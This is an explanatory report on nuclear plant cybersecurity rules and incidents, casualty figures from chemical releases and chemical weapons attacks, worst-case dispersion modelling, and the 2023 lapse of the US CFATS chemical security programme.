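The IAEA warns in 33-T against relying on isolation alone, because people who trust a single barrier tend to neglect ways of detecting an intruder who gets past it. Operators often point out that their reactor controls have no connection to the internet, but even an isolated system needs occasional updates, which staff bring in on discs, USB sticks or service laptops. In 2016 the operator of the Gundremmingen plant in Germany found common malware on a computer that was associated with fuel-handling equipment and had no internet connection. The malware did no reported harm to the plant.

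Security measures can also make a plant less safe. A virus scanner may slow a controller that has to act within a fixed time, and a badly designed login could delay an operator who needs to trip the reactor. Where safety and security conflict, the IAEA advises operators to keep the safety design and find another way to protect the system, such as scanning it only while it is out of service or monitoring it from a separate device. It also says they should not rely on written procedures alone for long and should never leave the system unprotected.

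The long life of nuclear equipment makes it harder to secure. Control systems can stay in use for decades, longer than some suppliers keep supporting them, and antivirus software may stop working with the old hardware. Adding security to an existing system also makes it more complicated, which can cause faults.

### Binding rules in the United States and Britain

US rules on computer security are legally binding on nuclear plant operators, unlike the IAEA's advice. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says it ordered plants to protect certain computers after the attacks of September 2001, then issued a general rule, 10 CFR 73.54, in March 2009. The rule gave existing power plants until 23 November 2009 to submit compliance plans. It was still in force in July 2026, according to *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* in the eCFR, the government's online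 edition of federal regulations.

The NRC requires nuclear plants to provide "high assurance" that their computers are adequately protected against cyberattacks, up to and including the design basis threat (*Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities*, 2010). The rule covers safety, security and emergency preparedness systems, along with supporting equipment that would harm those systems if compromised. The NRC reviews each operator's proposed cybersecurity plan and inspects the plant for compliance with it.

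In June 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade association, asked the NRC to narrow the rule so that it covered mainly computers whose compromise could lead directly to core damage or the sabotage of spent fuel. The institute said this was the rule's original intent. The NRC (2021) refused the request seven years later.

The institute's concern was reasonable, because securing harmless devices takes time away from securing important ones. But a narrower rule would also have carried risks. An intruder can use an unimportant computer to reach an important one, and a failed emergency communication system cannot damage a core but could leave nearby residents without a warning. Grading the protection, as the IAEA recommends, is a safer way to limit the work than excluding equipment altogether.

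In Britain, the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require a nuclear site to have a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and failing to follow the plan is an offence. Since 2017 ONR has judged plans against a set of outcomes called the Security Assessment Principles, which replaced more detailed model standards. An operator may choose its own measures but must convince ONR that they work.

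The IAEA sets out the arguments for both styles of regulation in 42-G. Detailed instructions are simple to apply and inspect, and the state does not have to share secret threat information with the operator. But they may not suit a particular site, and an operator can follow them all without being responsible for whether they are sufficient. Rules based on results let each site find its own solution, but only if both the operator and the regulator have enough expertise. The American and British systems both specify results and require an approved plan. The NRC also publishes a detailed set of acceptable controls, so American practice is closer to a mixture.

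ONR prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large site in north-west England that stores spent fuel, plutonium and radioactive waste, for computer security failures between 2019 and 2023. In June 2024 the company pleaded guilty to three offences. It had not adequately protected sensitive nuclear information on its network, and it had not arranged the annual security checks of its IT and operational technology that its approved plan required. In October 2024 a court fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs.

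ONR said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. *The Guardian* had reported in December 2023 that groups linked to Russia and China had broken into Sellafield's networks, which the company and the government denied. The convictions concern poor protection and missed checks, and do not establish an intrusion or any effect on nuclear safety. They are still troubling, because the missed checks might have revealed an intruder and because the offences continued for about four years at one of the most closely supervised industrial sites in Britain.

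### Incidents at nuclear plants

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, which was spreading across the internet at random, entered the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's network connection that bypassed the company's firewall. Its traffic disabled a display of important safety readings for almost five hours and another plant computer for about six. The reactor had been shut down for repairs since the previous year, and the operators had analogue instruments that the worm could not affect. Six months before the infection, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but the plant had not installed it.

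This incident is the closest malware is publicly known to have come to a safety function at a nuclear power plant. The display helps operators understand an emergency but does not trip the reactor or cool it. Losing it during an accident could have slowed their response.

Nobody has shown that the August 2006 incident at Browns Ferry in Alabama was a cyberattack, though it often appears in lists of nuclear cyberattacks. Both pumps that circulate water through the core of Unit 3 stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. The pump controllers had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the plant's internal network. Investigators could not determine whether a faulty controller had produced the traffic or had itself failed because of it. The shutdown worked and no radioactive material escaped. The case is useful mainly as evidence of common-cause failure, since one network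 problem stopped two pumps at once.

In December 2014 somebody stole documents from Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's reactors, and posted plant diagrams, manuals and employees' details online. The thief demanded that the company close three reactors by Christmas and threatened to destroy them otherwise. The company kept them running and nothing happened. The following March, South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

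The company said its reactor controls were on a separate network. Officials later disclosed that workers had removed a low-risk worm from devices connected to some plants' control systems. The worm had probably arrived on unauthorised USB sticks. The officials did not connect it with the theft and reported no damage. The separation seems to have kept the thief out of the controls but not the worm, which supports the IAEA's warning about isolation.

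In 2019, malware infected an office computer at Kudankulam, a nuclear plant in southern India. A plant official at first said that an attack on the plant's control system was not possible. The next day, 30 October, the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India confirmed the infection and said the computer belonged to an administrative network not connected to the plant's critical systems. Security researchers identified the malware as Dtrack, a spying tool that Kaspersky has linked to the North Korean group Lazarus. The evidence suggests theft of information, which can help in planning sabotage, but no public account describes an attempt to disturb the reactor.

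None of these incidents caused a release, and none is known to have changed or disabled a reactor's protection system. This is encouraging, but it covers only known cases, and operators and governments have reasons to keep others secret. Slammer spread at random, and the intruders in Korea and India seem to have wanted documents, so these incidents did not test the strongest defences. Stuxnet shows that a well-funded team can reach isolated computers at a nuclear site, but Natanz had no reactor, so the case does not show that the same team could have defeated a reactor's cooling, shutdown systems and containment.

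### Digital modernisation and small reactors

Operators replace analogue equipment with digital systems partly because they can no longer buy the parts. Digital systems also check themselves continuously, while a fault in an analogue safety channel can stay hidden until the next test. Digital systems keep records that help engineers explain unusual events, and some of their safety features also help against intruders. The IAEA notes, for example, that a controller is harder to manipulate with false data if it checks whether incoming data is valid.

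The argument against modernisation is that it adds software to functions that used to run without it, which introduces a risk of common-cause failure. Suppliers, service laptops and remote diagnostic links also give intruders more ways in. The balance of benefits and risks depends largely on which existing systems the operator keeps. A plant that adds digital monitoring but leaves the trip on a separate analogue system gains much of the benefit at little extra risk. If it moves control, monitoring and shutdown onto one shared digital platform, it becomes more exposed.

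Small modular reactors contain less fuel than large reactors and produce less heat after shutdown, so designers can rely more on passive cooling. NuScale says its reactor can shut down and cool itself indefinitely without operators, electric power or added water. If that holds in practice, an intruder who controlled every computer at the site would still have great difficulty melting the fuel.

Critics worry about how companies will run these reactors. To keep costs down, some developers plan smaller crews, one control room for several reactors and monitoring from a distant centre. These plans would add network connections and leave fewer people on site to notice a problem or operate equipment by hand. Because the reactors would be built in factories, many sites could also have identical controllers with the same flaws. Similar uniformity may have helped the intruders who attacked American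 water systems in July 2026.

Passive safety can outweigh these concerns only if it is independent of the digital controls. A cooling system that needs no pump may still need a valve to open, and its designers should have to show that no digital command can stop the valve from opening. One advantage of new designs over old plants is that engineers can include security from the start. The IAEA expects this to produce simpler and sturdier systems, partly because designers can leave out unneeded features such as remote access.

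The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is adapting its rules to the new reactor designs. One rule, 10 CFR 73.110, sets cybersecurity requirements intended to work for any reactor technology. The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* describes one way to comply for plants licensed under Part 53, the new framework for advanced reactors. Another guide, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, also covers plants licensed under the two older frameworks.

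## Deaths from industrial releases and from chemical weapons

There is no public evidence that any of the intrusions described so far killed anyone. Analysts have to use accidents, chemical weapon attacks and computer models to estimate how many people a successful intrusion could kill, and the estimates vary widely. In a US government planning scenario, a chlorine release kills 17,500 people, while an actual release of about 60 tons in a South Carolina town in 2005 killed nine.

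### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal and reached more than 500,000 people. Several of the plant's safeguards were out of service. Indian investigators blamed poor design and maintenance, while Union Carbide has long blamed sabotage by an employee.

The official count of immediate deaths from the Bhopal gas leak was 2,259. *Neurocognitive function in women affected by the Bhopal gas disaster* gives a range of 2,500 to 5,000, and *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*, a 2005 review, gives a figure of more than 3,800. *A comparative assessment of major international disasters* cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and reports of 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation*, which compares 105 industrial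 disasters, uses a single estimate of 20,000.

Some of these figures cover a few days and others cover twenty years. Even the number of early deaths is uncertain, because hospitals could not cope, and relatives and officials buried or cremated many of the dead quickly, often without a record.

The later deaths are harder to count because when someone dies of lung disease ten years after the leak, a doctor can rarely tell whether the gas caused it. Researchers have to compare the number of deaths with the number expected without the leak. At an ordinary death rate of about 8 per 1,000 people a year, about 80,000 of 500,000 people would have died over two decades anyway. An extra 15,000 to 20,000 deaths would raise that total by a fifth to a quarter. To detect such an increase reliably, researchers need a list of people who breathed the gas, a similar group who did not, and twenty years of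 records for both.

Nobody set up such a system at Bhopal, and according to *A comparative assessment*, no one measured people's exposure at the time. Many survivors fled when the plant restarted to use up its remaining methyl isocyanate, and never returned. *Epidemiologic Methods Lessons Learned from Environmental Public Health Disasters* describes how an international medical commission tried to reconstruct exposure a decade later. Models of the cloud were very imprecise because there was too little local weather data, so the commission asked people how far from the plant they had lived, how long they had been in the gas and whether they had fled or sheltered.

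The evidence firmly supports a toll of at least a few thousand deaths in the first days. A total of 20,000 is plausible, but no records exist that could confirm it.

### Graniteville

At about 2:39 a.m. on 6 January 2005, a freight train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran onto a side track and hit a parked train because a crew had left a switch in the wrong position. One of the moving train's three chlorine tank cars broke open beside a textile mill where about 180 people were working the night shift.

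The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision of Norfolk Southern Freight Train 192*, says that chlorine killed the engineer and eight other people. It also says that about 554 people went to hospital with breathing difficulties and that 75 of them were admitted. About 5,400 people within a mile of the crash had to leave their homes for several days. *Public Health Consequences from Hazardous Substances Acutely Released During Rail Transit*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reports nine deaths but counts at least 529 people who sought treatment. The two reports could agree this closely because few people died, the town was small and the hospitals kept working.

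Dunning and Oswalt, who studied the evacuation, list where the victims were. Three workers died inside the mill and two after leaving it on foot. A truck driver died in his cab, and another man died in a shack a block from the wreck. The engineer survived the collision but died afterward. They do not say where the ninth victim was.

### Tokyo, Halabja and Ghouta

On 20 March 1995, members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five underground trains in Tokyo. Thirteen people died, or fourteen including a woman who died of her injuries in 2020. Between about 5,500 and 6,300 people were hurt or sought treatment, depending on the count, but many had mild symptoms or none.

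On 16 March 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja in Iraq with chemical weapons. The attack killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people, mostly civilians. The lower figure comes from names that a researcher collected from survivors, and the higher one is the toll Kurdish authorities usually give.

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of opposition-held Damascus suburbs. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but did not count the dead. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, reported 355 deaths among about 3,600 patients at three hospitals it supported. French intelligence used videos to confirm at least 281 deaths, while the US government put the total at 1,429. A hospital count misses people who died at home, and the US government did not publish its method, so the true figure may lie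 anywhere between these estimates. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility.

| Event | Deaths | Injured or treated | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal, first days | about 2,300 to 10,000 | 200,000 to more than 500,000 | Thousands of deaths are certain, the exact number is not |
| Bhopal, next two decades | 15,000 to 20,000 more, by some estimates | included above | Low, because nobody tracked the survivors systematically |
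| Graniteville | 9 | 529 to 554 sought treatment, of whom hospitals admitted 75 | High |
| Tokyo | 13 or 14 | about 5,500 to 6,300, many only mildly affected | High for deaths, lower for injuries |
| Halabja | 3,200 to 5,000 | about 7,000 to 10,000 | Moderate, because the toll rests largely on survivors' accounts |
| Ghouta | about 280 to 1,429 | about 3,600 at three hospitals | Low for the total, high for the use of sarin |

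The lowest death count for Bhopal is higher than the highest for Ghouta, and estimates of early deaths at Bhopal overlap with those for Halabja. The death tolls at Graniteville and Tokyo were similar, although the Graniteville release happened because a train crew forgot to reset a rail switch, while the Tokyo attack was planned by a group with its own trained chemists.

The two categories also overlap, because armies and armed groups have used industrial chemicals as weapons. The German army released chlorine at Ypres in 1915. *Acute health effects after exposure to chlorine gas*, a medical study of the Graniteville chlorine release, mentions nine terrorist attacks with chlorine in Iraq, starting in January 2007. US officers said at the time that the explosions killed far more people than the chlorine did. These cases don't settle whether sabotaging a plant legally counts as using a chemical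 weapon.

### The worst-case circle

The EPA's Risk Management Program, a set of rules for preventing accidents, requires many companies that hold large amounts of toxic or flammable chemicals to calculate how far a release could reach. The EPA's *Evaluating Chemical Hazards in the Community* (1999) explains the calculation for the public.

The analyst starts with the largest amount that a single vessel or pipe could release and assumes unfavourable weather. The analyst also has to assume that any safeguard needing people or power fails, but may count passive protection, such as a dike, if it would survive the accident. A dispersion model, which predicts how a gas spreads and thins out in the air, then gives the distance at which the concentration falls to a fixed limit, called the endpoint. The analyst draws a circle of that radius around the site and counts the people who live inside it.

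The analysis starts from the release, whatever its cause, so it applies equally to sabotage and to a burst pipe. It cannot be used to determine whether an intruder could cause the release.

The count doesn't predict deaths either. The area is a circle because nobody knows in advance which way the wind will blow, and a single cloud would cover only part of it. The endpoint concentration is also far below a deadly one. Most people could breathe air at the endpoint concentration for an hour without irreversible harm or symptoms that would stop them escaping. People closer to the release could be in much more danger, but the count includes everyone inside the circle, whatever their risk.

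The EPA's guide says that worst-case scenarios are not meant to mark out a "public danger zone" and warns that distances beyond six miles are particularly uncertain, although companies have to calculate distances of up to 25 miles. *Offsite Consequence Analysis*, the agency's guidance for companies, adds that the worst case does not predict the likely results of an accident, and neither does the milder alternative that many sites must also prepare.

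The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2006), a report for the US Congress, says that at least 123 plants had more than a million people inside their circles, and more than 700 had at least 100,000. But half the worst cases for toxic chemicals covered 1,500 people or fewer.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a different method in 2004. It assumed that all the chemicals at a site escaped at once and moved with the prevailing wind, and it estimated deaths within a downwind wedge. Only two sites threatened a million or more people, compared with 123 under the EPA's method. DHS assumed larger releases than the EPA did, so replacing the EPA's circle with a wedge probably explains most of the difference.

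The circle usually exaggerates how many people a release would harm, but it can also leave people out. About 70 per cent of sites held more chemicals than would escape in the single release they analysed. The EPA designed the method for accidents, in which one vessel usually fails, so the Congressional Research Service warned that it might understate the worst result of a deliberate attack.

### Planning scenarios

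In July 2004 the Homeland Security Council, a White House body, issued 15 scenarios to help federal, state and local agencies prepare for the same disasters. Four involved chemicals, and the think tank Brookings (2016) lists their assumed casualties. The chlorine figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, which gives more detail.

| Scenario | Assumed deaths | Other assumed casualties |
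|---|---|---|
| Chlorine tank | 17,500 | 10,000 severe injuries and 100,000 others |
| Nerve agent | 6,000 | 350 injured |
| Petroleum facilities | 350 | 1,000 in hospital |
| Blister agent | 150 | 70,000 in hospital |

The scenarios do not show whether attacks on industry or nerve agents generally kill more people. People often cite the first row as evidence that an attack on industry could kill more, but the other industrial case has far fewer deaths than the nerve agent case. The scenarios are also not forecasts, because a scenario for an emergency exercise has to be large enough to strain hospitals and rescue services but does not have to be shown to be likely.

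According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS soon used more sophisticated models to estimate that a release at the country's highest-risk facility would kill fewer than 10,000 people, at least two-fifths fewer than in the planning scenario. It estimated that fewer than 40,000 people would show any effect, from a near-fatal injury to a minor skin blemish.

*The Washington Post* reported in March 2002 that a classified study by the US Army Surgeon General had found that a chemical release in a crowded area could injure or kill 2.4 million people, the largest figure in circulation. The Surgeon General's office later explained that this was the number who might seek medical treatment if a large plant released everything it held under the worst conditions. Such a number can be far higher than the death toll. After the Tokyo sarin attack, thousands of people went to hospital and thirteen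 or fourteen died. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the army later withdrew the study.

### Three ways to count Graniteville

Graniteville, where the death toll is undisputed, shows how far a worst-case population count can exceed the number of deaths. The car that broke open was a 90-ton chlorine car, and the Congressional Research Service says that many facilities storing chlorine in such cars reported worst-case circles with a radius of at least 14 miles. A circle of that size around Graniteville would include much of Augusta, Georgia, a city of roughly 200,000 people whose centre is about ten miles away. The population count for a similar car stored at the site would therefore probably have been well over 100,000, or more than 10,000 people for each death.

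Smaller areas give smaller counts.

| Who is counted | People |
|---|---|
| Residents of the seven postal districts most affected by the modelled cloud | about 45,000 |
| Residents of Graniteville | about 7,000 |
| People told to leave the area within a mile of the crash | about 5,400 |
| People taken to hospital with breathing difficulties | about 554 |
| People admitted to hospital | 75 |
| Deaths | 9 |

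The first figure comes from *Temporal Trends in Cardiovascular Hospital Discharges Following a Mass Chlorine Exposure Event*, a study of later heart disease, and the second from *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community*. Postal districts extend beyond the cloud, so 45,000 is not a count of people who breathed chlorine.

Fewer people died than were inside the circle partly because the cloud travelled in only some directions. A cloud that spread through an angle of 30 degrees would cover at most a twelfth of the circle, and less if the gas thinned out before reaching the edge. Jani, Wilson and colleagues, in *Assessment of an Irritant Gas Plume Model for Epidemiologic Study*, compared a model of the Graniteville cloud with the damage it caused. The model matched the locations of bleached plants and corroded metal within two kilometres, and matched fairly well the locations of animals that had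 died or fallen ill. The release was also smaller than a worst-case analysis would have assumed, because about 60 tons escaped rather than the whole carload.

Shelter probably reduced the toll as well. The crash happened in the middle of a January night, when most residents were presumably indoors. Outside air takes time to enter a closed building, so people inside breathe less of a passing cloud than people in the open. But three of the victims died inside the mill, so a building close to a release may not offer enough protection.

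The evacuation came too late to do much to limit deaths. Authorities did not order people within a mile to leave until 2:30 in the afternoon, almost twelve hours after the crash. Dunning and Oswalt report that responders had earlier used automated telephone calls to tell residents to shelter, and that neither the calls nor the evacuation was quick or efficient. The evacuation may have prevented later exposure, and it protected people in case the other two chlorine cars leaked.

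A modelled death toll also depends on assumptions about dose. The modeller estimates how much gas people at each place would breathe, and for how long, then uses a dose–response curve to convert that into a chance of death. These curves are based largely on animal experiments. The predicted death toll is much higher if the modeller assumes that everyone stays outdoors in the same place for an hour than if people are assumed to shelter or walk out of the cloud.

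Several modest corrections can together make an enormous difference. Suppose 100,000 people live in a circle, the cloud covers a twelfth of it, one in ten of the people in its path breathes a dangerous dose, and one in ten of those dies. The expected toll is

100,000 × 1/12 × 1/10 × 1/10 ≈ 83 deaths.

These fractions are invented, and in a real release they could be higher or lower. But none is extreme, and together they reduce the original count by a factor of 1,200.

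### Testing the models with real chlorine

The EPA's 1999 guide cautioned that few of the basic calculations in dispersion models could be checked in field tests. The US-led Jack Rabbit II trials, held at an army test site in Utah in 2015 and 2016, partly filled that gap. In each of nine trials, researchers released 5 to 20 tons of chlorine over flat desert. *Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models* compares the measured concentrations with predictions from 17 widely used models, which scientists in seven countries ran after the trials.

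*Jack Rabbit II Chlorine Release Experiments* (2022), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reports that the comparison examined three of the trials in detail. HSE uses one of the models, DRIFT, when it advises local authorities on building near hazardous sites. Its scientists concluded that DRIFT gave reliable predictions for large chlorine releases. They were assessing a tool their own agency relies on, but they tested it against measurements from an international exercise.

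*DRIFT dispersion model predictions for the Jack Rabbit II model inter-comparison exercise* reports that some sensors reached the top of their range, so the true concentrations may have been higher than the readings. DRIFT met the usual standards for heavy-gas models when compared with the more reliable data. These standards typically require about half the predictions to fall within a factor of two of the measurements. The paper also recommends more research on how much chlorine is lost to the ground as the cloud passes.

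A twofold error cannot explain a 10,000-fold gap between a population count and a death toll. Most of that gap must come from what the analyst counts and from assumptions about where people are and what they do. The trials did not test those assumptions. They also made the modellers' task easier by giving them all the same figures for the weather and the amount of gas released. In an emergency both may be uncertain, and a town has buildings and trees that a desert lacks.

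### Whether a release can be as deadly as a weapon

Bhopal is the best evidence that an industrial release can kill as many people as a chemical weapons attack. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2006 that experts generally expected chemical weapons to kill fewer people than nuclear or biological ones, partly because large quantities are difficult to make and bring to the target. An industrial site has already made or bought its chemicals, and thousands of US sites keep large quantities, often near towns. Even DHS's reduced estimate for the highest-risk facility allowed for more deaths than any of the attacks on Tokyo, Ghouta and Halabja caused.

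The opposing argument is that chemical accidents rarely kill people off site. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School examined accidents at about 14,500 facilities in the EPA's programme over the five years to June 1999. The companies had reported 1,913 accidents, which killed 33 employees and nobody off site. Nine people died at Graniteville, which *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community* calls one of the worst chlorine exposures the American public has suffered. On this view, large population counts and planning scenarios lead people to expect another Bhopal from events that usually harm a few workers.

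But most chemical attacks kill few people too. The Congressional Research Service quotes testimony from 1999 that 105 incidents involving chemical or biological weapons in the United States since 1900 had caused one death. Typical industrial accidents and chemical attacks kill few people or none, while the worst, such as Bhopal and Halabja, have killed thousands. It would be unfair to compare a typical event in one category with the worst in the other. The worst outcome of facility sabotage could therefore be comparable in severity to that of a chemical weapon, but the accident record gives no reason to think that a typical act of sabotage would come close to that.

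A US National Research Council committee faced the same dispute over casualty models. In *Realistic Chemical Incident Scenarios* (2006), it based its figures on past accidents so that critics could not dismiss its conclusions as the product of flawed modelling. It warned that these figures were neither a minimum nor a maximum, because an attacker might try to cause more deaths than an accident would but could not fully control the weather, how well people sheltered or how prepared the emergency services were.

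### From accidents to cyberattacks

Accidents are a good guide to what happens after a chemical escapes, because a given amount of gas, in the same place and weather, does the same harm whether a worn valve or an intruder released it. Researchers' findings from Graniteville on shelter and treatment would therefore also apply to a cyberattack.

Accidents are a much poorer guide to how much an intruder could release. At Graniteville a collision tore open a steel tank, and the chlorine planning scenario assumes that attackers use explosives. Someone working through a network has neither way of breaching a tank, and would still have to get past the plant's mechanical and passive layers of protection. The scenario's figure of 17,500 deaths is therefore not an estimate for a cyberattack, and nobody has published a comparable estimate that accounts for those layers.

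Experts told congressional auditors in 1999 that terrorists would not need sophisticated knowledge to use toxic industrial chemicals. That judgement was not about computer intrusions and doesn't apply to them, because they require knowledge of the industrial process as well as hacking skill.

Accident rates don't measure how often such an attack would succeed, and few deliberate attacks are on record. The National Research Council cites a database reaching back to 1933 that listed ten possible attacks on the chemical industry, two of them probably accidents. The only confirmed attack with serious consequences caused property damage. No known cyberattack has caused mass casualties through a chemical release. That is mildly reassuring, but there have been too few attempts to estimate how likely the next one is to kill people.

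## US chemical facility security rules and their 2023 lapse

From 2007 until July 2023, the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme required American companies holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to protect them from terrorist attacks, including cyberattacks. Congress let the programme expire and had not restored it by late 2026. Several safety rules still apply to chemical plants, but most inland plants no longer have a federal duty to secure their control systems against intruders.

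### From the chemical list to the inspection

Congress ordered the programme in a 2006 spending law, and DHS ran it, in its last years through CISA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the programme's handling of computer security in GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). The process had six main steps:

1. DHS listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest", such as chlorine and ammonia, and set a threshold quantity and concentration for each.
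2. A site that acquired a listed chemical above the threshold had 60 days to submit a Top-Screen, an online survey of what it held and how it stored it.
3. DHS estimated the risk from the site's vulnerability, the possible consequences and the threat of an attack. It placed high-risk sites in one of four tiers, with tier 1 the most dangerous, and required nothing further of the rest.
4. A high-risk site had 120 days to submit a security vulnerability assessment and a site security plan. The plan had to show how the site met, or would meet, 18 performance standards on matters such as fencing, access control, staff checks and cybersecurity.
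5. Inspectors compared the plan with the site, and DHS approved it or asked for changes.
6. Inspectors returned within 12 to 18 months, and periodically after that, to check that the company was following the plan. DHS could order corrections and impose fines.

The chemical list covered three dangers. "Release" meant a toxic, flammable or explosive chemical escaping at the site, and "theft or diversion" meant someone taking a chemical to make a weapon. "Sabotage" covered only chemicals that become dangerous when mixed with something readily available, such as water. If an intruder had made a plant discharge its own chlorine, that would therefore have come under "release".

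Few sites got past the third step. In 2023 CISA classed about 3,200 sites as high-risk, or 7 per cent of the roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals, according to GAO's September 2026 audit, *Chemical Security*. The standards specified results, and each company could choose how to achieve them if DHS approved its measures.

Congress exempted from CFATS public water systems, wastewater treatment works, port sites covered by maritime security law, sites run by the Departments of Defense and Energy, and sites regulated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The exemptions avoided double regulation at ports and nuclear plants, which already had security rules. They are harder to defend for water works, which had few binding rules on computer security. A water plant could store as much chlorine as a chemical warehouse and have none of the warehouse's duties under CFATS.

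### The cybersecurity standard

Standard 8 required sites to "deter cyber sabotage", in particular by preventing unauthorised on-site or remote access to critical process controls. Under CISA's *CFATS Risk-Based Performance Standard (RBPS) 8*, critical systems could include those that controlled a process containing a listed chemical and those connected to such a system.

Most of the measures CISA suggested were ordinary good practice, such as changing default passwords and giving people only the access their jobs required. For control systems, it also suggested restricting access across each system's boundaries, monitoring critical networks in real time, disabling unneeded functions and providing backup power. The boundary restrictions would have addressed one of the failures at Petro Rabigh, the poor separation of the safety network. CISA did not mention safety instrumented systems or the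 key switches on their controllers in its list.

Inspectors expected more of sites that relied more heavily on networked systems to handle or guard their chemicals. In February 2020, CISA estimated the share of sites at each level of reliance.

| Reliance on networked systems | Share of sites | Who could inspect | What CISA expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 76% | Any inspector | Security policies, access control, password management, staff training |
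| Partial | 20% | An inspector with extra training or an analyst from headquarters | All of the above, plus regular audits, a record of the network's design and an incident response system |
| Significant | 4% | An inspection team drawing on a specialist cyber analyst | All of the above, plus network monitoring, limits on remote access and recovery plans |

By these estimates, about 800 of the 3,300 sites then covered relied on networked systems to more than a minimal degree.

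GAO found several weaknesses in how DHS applied the standard. The guidance for companies dated from May 2009, a year before researchers discovered Stuxnet, and DHS had neither revised it nor set up a process for updating it. Patrick Coyle, who writes the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2020), described the guidance's cyber section as seven pages of broad overview. Three of the five trade associations GAO interviewed still found the guidance useful as a baseline, but two said their larger members had outgrown it.

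Inspectors read policies, interviewed staff and toured server rooms, but they did not test whether anyone could break in. CISA reasonably worried that probing a live system might disrupt the plant. An inspector could ask for a demonstration of a security control, but the company could refuse and provide documents instead. Inspections therefore gave better evidence of which protections a site had than of whether those protections would stop an intruder.

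In July 2019 DHS also had only 136 inspectors and two cyber analysts for the whole country, and it did not systematically track which inspectors had completed cybersecurity training. DHS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations but carried out only one, adopting a process for reviewing its guidance. In January 2025 GAO closed the other five because the programme no longer existed.

### The Senate objection in July 2023

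Congress had kept CFATS on short authorisations from the start, partly because the programme had been badly managed. According to C&EN's *Plant Security Gains Ground*, DHS had not approved a single site security plan by 2012, five years after the programme began. New managers then overhauled the process, and DHS approved more than 800 plans in 18 months. Congress gave the programme its own law in 2014 and later extended it several times.

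On 25 July 2023 the House of Representatives passed another two-year extension, by 409 votes to 1 according to Axios. The next day Gary Peters, the Democratic chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, asked the Senate to approve it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. The Senate could still have passed the bill through its slower ordinary procedure, but it left for its August recess without doing so.

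Paul said he would let the extension pass if the Senate attached his own bill to prevent duplicative federal programmes. Peters (2023) replied on the Senate floor that Paul's bill was unrelated and that several committees had concerns about it. Paul also objected to CFATS itself, arguing that companies already had an incentive to protect hazardous chemicals and that national regulations favoured big companies over smaller competitors. He predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*. He said companies had had 20 years to strengthen their sites and would not now tear down their fences.

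The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) expired at the end of 27 July 2023, so about 3,300 sites no longer had to comply with them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cancelled its inspections and moved about 100 inspectors to a voluntary programme. Axios expected Congress to renew the law in September.

### What CISA says the lapse cost

*Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023) gave CISA's estimates for the first four months of the lapse. Kelly Murray, who headed chemical security at the agency, was also urging Congress to restore the programme.

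- CISA had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, more than a third of which found security gaps, so hundreds of gaps had probably gone unnoticed.
- CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month, or 300 a day, against the government's terrorist watchlist, so about 36,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals or critical equipment without a check.
- At least 200 more sites had acquired chemicals that would have brought them into the screening process.

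Other versions of these estimates differ slightly. An article in HSToday, a homeland security publication, puts the number of unchecked people at 41,000 and the number of new sites at 180. All the estimates assume that earlier rates would have continued.

Inspection rates are fairly good evidence that CISA missed some gaps, but they do not show how serious the gaps were. The examples CISA gave GAO included unmonitored intrusion alarms, badly labelled chemicals and missing background checks, but none involved a process control system.

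Murray also wrote that CISA would probably have identified a known or suspected terrorist during those four months. The agency later told GAO that it had found 13 people on the watchlist among about 500,000 it had checked. At that rate, 36,000 checks would produce about 0.9 matches on average, which gives roughly a 60 per cent chance of at least one. The chance is lower if calculated by time, since 13 matches in seven and a half years is about one every seven months. Her claim was plausible, but the chance was not much better than even, and a match does not prove that someone was planning an attack.

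Watchlist checks also catch only insiders with known or suspected terrorist ties. Vitek Boden, the contractor who spilled sewage in Maroochy Shire, had a grievance against the council and probably would not have been on a terrorist watchlist.

### The breach of CISA's own records

From 23 to 26 January 2024, six months after CFATS expired, an intruder had access to part of the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the system in which CISA kept companies' Top-Screen surveys, vulnerability assessments, site security plans and the names of people submitted for checking. The intruder used a weakness in an Ivanti remote-access product, and CISA took the system offline when it noticed the activity.

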